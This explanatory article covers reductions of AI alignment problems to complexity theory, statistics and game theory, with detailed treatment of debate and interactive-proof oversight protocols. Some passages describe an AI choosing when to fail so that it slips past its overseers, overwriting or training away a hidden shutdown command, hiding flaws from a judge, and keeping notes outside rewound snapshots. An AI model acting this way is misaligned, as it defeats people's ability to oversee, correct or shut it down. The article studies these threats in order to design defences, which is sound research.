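# Reducing alignment problems to better-understood formal problems

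## What it means to reduce one problem to another

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Many of its central problems have no agreed mathematical form. Some researchers therefore translate an alignment problem into one already studied in another field, such as complexity theory, statistics or game theory, hoping to use that field's theorems. In computer science, the strict version of such a translation is a reduction, which is a method that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, so that solving the second instance also solves the first.

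Researchers have proposed translations of this kind for much of the field. Overseeing a stronger AI becomes an interactive proof, in which a weak party checks the claims of a powerful one. Inferring what people want from what they do becomes an inverse problem, in which one reasons from effects back to causes. Training a chatbot on people's preferences becomes classification, and combining the preferences of many people becomes voting. One proposal for getting a machine to accept shutdown adjusts the machine's goals so that shutdown makes no difference to the value it expects. Another treats the person and the machine as partners in a game whose goal only the person knows. The halting problem, which no program can solve in general, limits how well anyone can check in advance what an AI will do. Some of these links are theorems, though often based on assumptions about people that hold only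 roughly, and others are closer to analogies.

### Methods go one way, hardness the other

Suppose a calculator can add, subtract, square and divide by four, but has no key for multiplication. Its owner can still multiply a by b, because

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

For 7 × 5, the two squares are (7 + 5)² = 144 and (7 − 5)² = 4. Their difference is 140, and a quarter of that is 35. The formula reduces multiplication to squaring, so anyone with a good method for squaring also has a good method for multiplying.

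The same formula also shows that if multiplication is slow on a certain machine, squaring must be slow there too, since a fast way to square would give a fast way to multiply. When A reduces to B, then, methods for B can be used to solve A, and if A is hard, so is B. This holds only if the conversion is fast, because a slow conversion could solve A by itself, without help from B. Complexity theorists usually require the conversion to run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

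The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. To solve an alignment problem, a researcher has to reduce it to a problem people can already solve. Showing that the alignment problem is hopeless in general requires reducing a problem already known to be hopeless to it. Showing that the alignment problem is a special case of a hard problem proves little, because hard problems often have easy special cases. For example, sorting a list of numbers is easy, but it is a special case of finding the shortest route through many cities, which is a famously hard problem. If each number marks the position of a city on a straight road, the shortest route from the lowest city through all the others visits them in sorted order.

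### Why alignment researchers want reductions

One reason to reduce alignment problems to better-understood formal ones is that more people can then work on them. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute expected that many gaps in current proposals could become "well-defined subproblems within existing fields", such as theoretical computer science. The team planned to find and fund experts in those fields who were not working on alignment. It thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the alignment field had, partly because a person can work on most of them without understanding the whole safety argument they belong to.

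The idea also appears in the technical proposals. A person reading a long program written by an AI often cannot tell whether it will run correctly. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* says oversight methods for such cases aim "to reduce harder problems to easier ones", meaning ones where human judgment is reliable. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, is one such method. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the institute adds that it wants to know when such methods are provably impossible and how to bound their error. A proof of impossibility is useful because it can keep people from working for years on a method that cannot succeed.

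Another reason is that some researchers distrust experiments as the only evidence, because all tests so far concern existing systems and the worry is about later ones. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the AISI team and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026, wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people control will continue in situations they cannot easily control. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, takes cryptography as its precedent. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. People once designed codes ad hoc and patched them after each break. Later, researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. It is much less clear whether AI safety can follow the same path, because a cryptographic definition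 can confine itself to messages, keys and an attacker's computing power, while a definition of safe AI will probably have to include something about what people want and how well they judge.

### An exact equivalence can lose approximate answers

A perfect translation between two problems may carry over less than it seems to, even when both are purely mathematical. In a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, a vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line, and an independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. A set of points touches every line exactly when no line joins two of the remaining points. The points outside the smallest vertex cover therefore form the largest independent set, and whoever can find one can find the other by taking the remaining points. Each problem reduces to the other, which is what it means for them to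 be equivalent.

Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method finds it in polynomial time for every arrangement of points and lines. People therefore settle for covers that are nearly smallest. The standard method picks any line that the cover does not yet touch, adds both of its ends to the cover, and repeats until the cover touches every line. The result is at most twice the smallest size, because the picked lines share no points and every cover must contain at least one of the two ends that the method adds for each.

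When 100 points are joined by lines into 50 separate pairs, the smallest cover has one point from each pair, so it has 50 points and leaves 50 independent ones. The standard method takes both points of every pair, so its cover has all 100 points. This meets the method's guarantee of a cover at most twice the size of the smallest one, but the independent set it leaves is empty.

| | Points in the cover | Independent points left |
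|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 50 | 50 |
| Standard method | 100 | 0 |

The translation loses more in some cases than in others. If the smallest cover of 100 points has 10, the method takes at most 20 and leaves at least 80 independent points, which is close to the best possible 90. As the smallest cover approaches half of all the points, the guaranteed number of independent points falls to zero.

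No conversion, however clever, can preserve the guarantee unless P = NP. For vertex cover, as *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) notes, known efficient algorithms come within a factor of two. For independent set, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best answer, however small, unless P = NP. *Affine reductions for LPs and SDPs* (2014) describes the same difference for linear programs, a standard tool for such problems. Beating a factor of two for vertex cover is also NP-hard. This is a known consequence of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain puzzles even approximately. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

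Two problems can have the same best answers but differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate. Complexity theorists use the term "approximation-preserving reduction" for a translation that also turns nearly best answers to one problem into nearly best answers to the other. Alignment usually needs this stronger property because training a neural network almost never produces an exact optimum.

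### Agents, rewards and choices

Most of the alignment cases concern an agent that acts over time, which is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position, load and battery level, and the actions might be to move, pick up a parcel or recharge.

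A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or steps, and the agent's task is to maximize the total. If the robot gets one point for each parcel it delivers, its best policy is the one that delivers the most parcels on average. Regret is the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one. If the best policy would deliver 100 parcels a day and the robot's policy delivers 92, its regret is 8 points a day.

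Regret can be used to check whether an approximate solution to the formal problem is also an approximate solution to the original one. Suppose a learned reward function's estimate of the total value of every policy is off by at most 3 parcels a day. The policy with the highest estimate then has a regret of at most 6 parcels a day, since its estimate can be 3 too high and the estimate for the truly best policy can be 3 too low. This bound depends on the estimates being accurate for every policy. If they are accurate only for the kinds of behaviour in the training data, the policy with the highest estimate may behave differently, and its regret can be far larger.

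To learn a reward function from people, researchers need some assumption about how people choose. The most common is the logistic choice rule: a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature, a number that sets how noisy the choices are. With two options it is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it comes to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of A − value of B) / temperature)).

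If A is worth 1 more than B, the person prefers A 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at a temperature of 1, and 55% at a temperature of 5.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots, combines these pieces. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a second neural network that scores answers, so that the gaps between its scores match people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to adjust the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The weak point is people's choices, because they may contain systematic errors and the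 Bradley–Terry model allows only for random noise. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons human judges may introduce such errors into the training signal.

### Theorems, assumptions and analogies

Finding covers and finding independent sets are both mathematical problems, so the theorem that they are equivalent doesn't depend on facts about the world. But a theorem about alignment usually needs premises about how people or trained networks behave, and it applies to real systems only as far as those premises hold.

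For example, if the logistic rule holds at temperature 1 and a person prefers A with frequency p, the gap between how much they value A and the alternative is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A frequency of 73% therefore implies a gap of 1. But suppose the person stops paying attention one time in ten and answers by tossing a coin. Even with unlimited data, a true gap of 1 now looks like 0.89, an error most users of the method could tolerate, while a true gap of 5 looks like 2.8. The same rate of inattention distorts the estimate more when the preference is stronger.

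An assumption about errors that works in one field may also not hold in another. UK AISI hopes for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process meets its specification if it has enough data, computing time and other resources. Guarantees based on learning theory usually allow a small rate of failure, and the standard theory treats the failures as random. An advanced AI, however, might be able to choose when it fails. Suppose a system handles a million requests and fails on one in ten thousand, or a hundred in total. If the failures are random, most of them may be harmless, but a system working against its overseers could keep the same failure rate and fail on the hundred requests where failure does the most harm.

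Sometimes a proof is sound but concerns a slightly different property from the one people need. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson discusses hiding a shutdown command inside an AI model so well that the model itself could not find it. There are cryptographic arguments that this is possible for certain classes of model, though he thinks they need more work. But a command that nobody can find may still be easy to remove. The model could wrap itself in code that overwrites any output resembling a shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the command. Aaronson does not know how to define "unremovable" in the sense that safety requires, and without a definition the property cannot be proved.

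An analogy lacks even the first step of a reduction, because one side of the comparison has no formal statement. Researchers can use an analogy to decide what to try, but it doesn't guarantee that the attempt will work. Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team wanted to know whether theorems on interactive proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy checker might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Those theorems assume there is a mathematical statement to check, and nobody has one for the claim that an AI will be nice and do what its user wants. Aaronson suggests that finding it may be "like, 90% of the problem", though he still hopes that something will come of the idea.

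Actual research programmes often fall between a theorem and an analogy. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks, whose training may not strictly satisfy the assumptions. The plan is reasonable if small departures from the assumptions do only a little harm, but a theorem that covers only the ideal case does not show whether that is true.

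Much the same questions therefore apply to each of the alignment cases:

- What does the reduction map to what, and in particular, what stands for the person?
- Which way does it run?
- What must be true of people and machines for it to be exact?
- How much does a small violation of those assumptions cost?
- Which of the other field's results carry over, and do they still hold for approximate answers?

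## Oversight as an interactive proof: what stands for the human

In an interactive proof, a model from complexity theory, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and has only polynomial time, but it can choose its questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them, and it can reject if the answers are inconsistent. Shafi Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, introduced the model in 1985 with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and László Babai published a variant the same year.

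In the alignment version, the AI is the prover, the overseer is the verifier, and the statement to be proved is that the AI's output is the correct result of a task, which the theory treats as a computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Having a lawyer read an entire draft costs far too much for a single training label. The developers would like a verdict on the whole draft that they can trust even though the lawyer judges only a few passages.

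An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that if the statement is false, any prover has at most a small probability of getting the verifier to accept it. Theorists often allow a probability of 1/3, because repetition shrinks it quickly. If the verifier accepts only when ten independent runs all succeed, the probability of accepting a false statement is at most 1 in 59,049.

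Soundness makes the model attractive for alignment. An advanced AI might choose when to fail, and soundness holds even against a prover that chooses in the worst possible way. The overseer does not need to know the AI's goals or internal workings.

### What one untrusted prover can prove

A prover can show that a graph has a small vertex cover by exhibiting one, but it is much less obvious how to show that none exists. Whether interactive proofs could establish such statements was a large open question until 1989, when Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method. As *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) recounts, they showed that a single prover can convince a verifier of the value of a matrix's permanent, a sum similar to the determinant. Counting the vertex covers of a given size reduces to computing permanents,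 so a prover can show that no such cover exists by proving that the count is zero.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, as well as deciding who wins many board games of limited length, where the question is "is there a move for me such that, for every reply, there is a move for me such that ...". Interactive proofs can't handle any problem outside PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to work out a prover's best strategy. So IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, is equal to PSPACE.

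The proof turns a logical formula into polynomials. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). "There is a y" combines the values at y = 0 and y = 1 using the rule for "or". "For every x" multiplies the values at x = 0 and x = 1.

Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true". It is false, because no y works when x is false. In the recoded version, "there is a y" turns xy into 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − x), which is just x. The values of x at 0 and 1 multiply to 0, which again means false. A dishonest prover has to defend a value of 1, and the exchange might go as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo 101:

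1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that remains after the step for y. The correct answer, x, would give a product of 0, so the prover sends the constant 1 instead.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 5. The correct polynomial has the value 5 there and the prover's has the value 1, so the prover must now defend a false value at x = 5.
3. The verifier asks for the polynomial in y when x = 5. The correct answer is 5y, which would again expose the prover, so it sends the constant 1.
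4. The verifier picks y = 7 at random and works out xy for itself. It gets 35, the prover's polynomial gives 1, and the verifier rejects.

A lying prover goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial and the correct one agree. The verifier here accepts only straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 2 in 101. Picking from a larger range of numbers makes the chance negligible. Longer formulas need an extra step to keep the polynomials simple, but the verifier's work still grows only polynomially. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps.

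### Why human judgment breaks the proof

In the last step the verifier evaluated the formula at x = 5 and y = 7, which are neither true nor false. That was easy because the formula was written out and the verifier could do the arithmetic. Suppose instead that the formula contains the condition "a competent lawyer would accept reply y to objection x". The lawyer can judge an objection and a reply encoded in zeros and ones, but a string of fives and sevens doesn't encode anything the lawyer could judge. A powerful prover could make up values for such strings, but the verifier couldn't check them.

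Complexity theorists represent a black box of this kind as an oracle, which every party can query but nobody can inspect. A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. If the oracle's answers are random, then with probability 1 some problems can be solved in polynomial memory using the oracle but have no interactive proof, even one that uses the oracle.

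In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI drew from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to matter for AI safety. He did not define exactly what counts as failing to relativise, and he would welcome an exception, since techniques that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule applies only where something like human judgment does the checking. If a task has an exact mathematical checker, the polynomial methods are available again. Relativising is also not sufficient, because an oracle that both sides can consult represents human intuition and its limits but does not limit what the machines can intuit.

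### Two provers who compete

In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had already proposed getting around the obstacle with a debate between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. They proved that DEBATE = PSPACE, meaning that debates with a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result holds relative to any oracle.

The proof is short because a formula with alternating quantifiers describes a game. One debater chooses a value wherever the formula has "there is", and the other chooses wherever it has "for every". After the last choice, the judge evaluates the formula once. In the example above, the debater who attacks the statement chooses x = false, and no choice of y can then make the formula true. If the statement is instead "for every objection there is a reply that a competent lawyer would accept", one side states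 an objection, the other replies, and the lawyer judges that single exchange. Because all the values are actual objections and replies, the lawyer never has to judge a string of numbers.

The second prover makes up for the lost algebra, and the same trade works for larger classes. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as satisfying an enormous circuit that has a short description. RE contains every problem for which some program would eventually confirm each "yes", even if no program can recognise every "no". Irving compared what each class demands:

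| Class | If the result need not relativise | If it must |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate and may collude | Two competing provers, each able to question the other as an oracle |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into a memory of any size |

The entry for NEXP is a form of cross-examination that Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020. One debater can question a second, who must answer each question without knowing the earlier answers, much as investigators question witnesses in separate rooms. To stay consistent, the second debater has to commit to one complete solution, even if it is far too long for the judge to read. Irving does not take the last row seriously as engineering, since no computer has unlimited memory.

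The middle and right-hand columns also differ in what the overseer has to assume about the provers. In the middle column the provers may all be dishonest, but the theorems in the right-hand column require two provers who compete with each other and play as well as possible. The guarantee fails if both provers have the same reason to deceive the judge.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

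A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the bits the judge must inspect, a number they call debate query complexity. They found that O(log n) bits, for inputs of length n, are enough to decide everything that efficient debates can decide. The problems decidable with this many bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that may depend on the input's length but not its content.

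Their method is a simpler kind of cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, looks up Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, and checks whether they agree. For a computation with m logic gates, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

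The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This slightly overstates the result. Any problem whose answer depends on all million bits needs at least 20 queries, and the number the method guarantees will be enough grows with the size of the computation. That growth is slow enough that the number stays small in practice.

Lower bounds for debate can also imply lower bounds for circuits. A proof that debate needs at least log₂(n) + 6 bits for a problem in NP would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n, so proving such a lower bound for debate is at least as difficult as making progress on a famous problem about circuits.

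The 23-bit count is a limited measure of human effort. Most of the bits only specify where to look, and the rest are for checking a single step of logic. If that step were a question about human values, somebody might have to read several pages to answer it, and the paper leaves open how such questions would change the total. The result also relies on Bob always finding the faulty step, which real debaters may be unable to do when an argument is obfuscated.

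### Back to a single prover

Chen and colleagues want to remove the second prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable AI models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

A single prover cannot work for every task. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult an oracle with random answers (the "random oracle model", or ROM). It proves that for some computations of t steps, no verifier can work with far fewer than t questions to the oracle, even if it can converse with the prover at length and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

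For example, a task might ask whether the number of "yes" answers among 10,000 judgments is even. Changing any one judgment changes the result. A verifier that checks 1,000 judgments will miss a given one nine times in ten. A dishonest prover can reverse one judgment and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would if the reversed judgment were the real one. The verifier can detect this only if it checks that judgment.

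Chen and colleagues start from the observation that few people would want an important decision to depend on whether a count is even. They define a computation as ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For robust computations, they construct proofs that use one prover and do not assume it is truthful. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, which matters because real AI systems have limited computing power.

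In the simplest of their protocols to describe, the prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different list. It then proves, by established methods, that the computation gives the claimed output with those answers. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so a modest sample will probably include a wrong one.

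Suppose an AI reviews a company's records and reports that the company broke a certain law. The report rests on 10,000 small judgments, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 1% of them changed. So the conclusion can be false only if more than 100 judgments are wrong. In that case, one random check misses all the errors with probability below 0.99, and t independent checks miss them with probability below 0.99ᵗ. The chance that a false conclusion survives is under 5% after 299 checks and under 1% after 459. The number of checks depends only on the robustness, so a report based on a million judgments with the same robustness would need no more.

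The contract that motivated the work is less well suited to this method. If one bad clause can ruin a contract, the verdict that every clause is acceptable is not robust. With 10,000 clauses, 299 random checks would find a single bad one only about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against a careless reader, but it doesn't make a few hundred checks enough. If 101 people judge every clause, an AI can reverse the verdict on one clause by misreporting 51 of 1,010,000 answers, and finding one of those 51 with 95% probability takes almost 60,000 random checks. The designer would have to change how the verdict depends on the clauses, which may not be possible if every clause matters legally.

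Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem for computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the oracle the question encoded there, and compares the reply with the committed answer. If any of the committed answers are wrong, the two will almost certainly differ, because different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, just as two different lines meet at most once. The method works for databases, which have a standard extension to polynomials, but not for the lawyer, whose judgments are not defined on inputs such as strings of fives and sevens.

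The protocol with fingerprints is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released preprints with AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites these preprints as a reason to be wary of relying on unproven assumptions. Its protocol replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which overseers can do to software but not to people. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks the next question. The AI cannot adapt its later answers to the earlier questions because it has no memory of them.

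A test of this used an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time, and the computation checked whether it assigned most of a large set of such views to a given digit. With about 67 million views, the verifier needed around 80 queries to get its chance of error below one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

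The experiment shows that the protocol runs with tolerable overhead, but it provides little evidence about whether real tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was not close, and they point out that a verifier with no prover could have estimated a plain majority by sampling about as many views. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store notes anywhere the snapshot does not cover, which is hard to rule out for an agent with access to files or the internet.

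### The human as a verifier who makes mistakes

In all these protocols the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly, and the human appears only as the oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. If the lawyer has a blind spot, the theory still treats the lawyer's answer as correct, so an AI that reproduces the blind spot passes every check.

Unlike people, an oracle also gives the same answer every time. In the example of the company's records, suppose the AI's 10,000 judgments are all correct, but the person checking them makes a random mistake 1% of the time. If a single mismatch leads to rejection, the honest AI passes 299 checks only 5% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches but would then need more checks to tell human mistakes from AI errors.

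Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the human the other role. A person questions a language model about a claim that is true or false regardless of what the person thinks, and the person may make mistakes in checking the answers. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

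1 − c(1 − q).

The smaller this number, the stronger the evidence from a passed check. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these numbers over all passed checks falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most that limit, however the AI adapts its answers. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

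These two guarantees conflict, and when each check reveals little, the person has to be almost perfect for both to hold. In one of the paper's examples, a conference organizer looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking one randomly chosen requirement at a time. Suppose there are 20 requirements and the AI always answers adequately. An organizer who never errs needs 59 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. One who gets each check right 95% of the time needs only slightly more, 62, but the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all drops to 4%. If the organizer gets each check right 99.9% of the time, that chance is 94%.

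Stronger checks need fewer rounds. To test whether somebody has multiplied two matrices correctly, one can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with redoing the whole multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

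| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One complete check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, but the figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If the complete multiplication is half as demanding as the paper assumes, it also meets both.

No experiment with people has yet measured c, and the theorem requires it to hold for every answer the AI might give, including answers designed to confuse. A persuasive AI could make people less reliable when reliability matters most. The model also applies only to claims with a definite truth value, such as the claim that a schedule has a conflict, which can be checked against fixed records. Whether a contract is fair may have no answer apart from human judgment, in which case there is no independent standard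 for counting the human's mistakes.

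## Oversight as an interactive proof: limited debaters and fallible judges

The theorem that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE does not account for the limited computing power of real debaters or the mistakes of real judges. Theorists have made good progress on the debaters' limits but less on the judges' mistakes, which have come up repeatedly in experiments so far.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

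In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to say which of the ten claims is false. Alice then divides the interval Bob picks into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until one candidate is left, which the judge can test by division.

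Bob knows that Alice is lying, because the standard Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a feasible time for numbers this large, a difficulty that RSA encryption depends on. Bob can only guess at each level, and his chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice therefore wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

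This is an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The theorem about PSPACE is still true, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would find the factor, but it doesn't apply to any Bob that somebody could build. Such arguments had also come up, unplanned, in experiments with human debaters.

Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because he could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge could not tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

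### Writing the whole argument out

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by giving up recursion. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. This leaves no unexplained subclaim that could contain a hidden flaw, so an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power. The person may have to judge only one step.

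Doubly-efficient debate requires a much longer written argument than recursive debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, the opposing debater might object that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute might then narrow to a single call to a software library, and the judge might only have to look up which version of the library is in use. In a doubly-efficient debate, the AI would have to document in advance why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism. If each claim splits into ten smaller claims at each of six levels, a recursive debate follows one path of six steps, while the written argument has to cover a million claims at the lowest level.

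### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bring recursion back and change Bob's job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in those estimates. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches Alice's answer.
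2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A trusted random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what follows for the question. On average, Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if Alice named the right direction, and loses it if not. Bob gets the opposite.
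5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
6. At the last level a person judges the subclaim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This makes the overall claim certainly false, although each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If a person judges next, Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so the average gain is zero. To do better, Alice would need to know something about which subclaim is false. The theorem lets Bob consult Alice's strategy, so Bob can use that knowledge too.

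The theorem shows that an honest Alice earns at least a fixed baseline reward on average if she can answer every subclaim and her argument meets a further condition called stability. If Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to 80% of the baseline plus a small error. Lying therefore lowers Alice's average reward, even when nobody can find the lie.

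The proof shows that such a Bob exists but gives no usable way to find him. It constructs Bob's probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so training would have to find Bob by other means. Bob's strategy also has to fit the particular Alice, so the paper recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to divide each claim into very few subclaims.

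### Why some true arguments lose

Now suppose that Alice is honest, all ten subclaims are true, and the conclusion needs all ten. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He says that the conclusion is certainly false because one subclaim is false, but that he doesn't know which one, so each is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, and each subclaim's probability is off by only 10 percentage points, so Alice has only a small error to exploit at each step. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would say the same things, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases.

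Stability limits how much small errors can add up. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because if each has a 10% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion always fails. When a conclusion needs only a majority of the evidence and two thirds supports it, ρ is about 4, however many pieces of evidence there are.

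Every step with q subclaims is stable for ρ = q, so developers could make any argument stable by setting ρ high enough. But the baseline reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of the debate. At ρ = q, the signal is about as faint as in the original recursive debate with a Bob who picks subclaims at random, so prover-estimator debate is an improvement only if ρ is well below q.

The theorem needs stability for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can win whether or not it is stable. If her argument is true but too sensitive, an honest Alice may lose, and the developers get no answer they can use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement reasonable for questions that rest on many imprecise human judgments, since an argument that fails if any one of them is slightly off deserves suspicion. But a mathematical proof usually fails if any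 one step fails, so they suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for the rest. It is unclear how many important questions have answers that depend on every step but include steps no program can check.

The main theorem in the first preprint, from 2025, had an error caused by the definition of stability. The original definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. The corrected definition limits errors in the probability of each subclaim alone. The difference matters because errors can occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 pieces of evidence support a conclusion, and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, they will almost never overturn the majority. If they always come in groups of 17, they can overturn it 39% of the time. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li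 and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors.

### A random check, and the most it can achieve

The corrected condition leads to a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that measures how easily somebody could hide a set of errors that changes a result.

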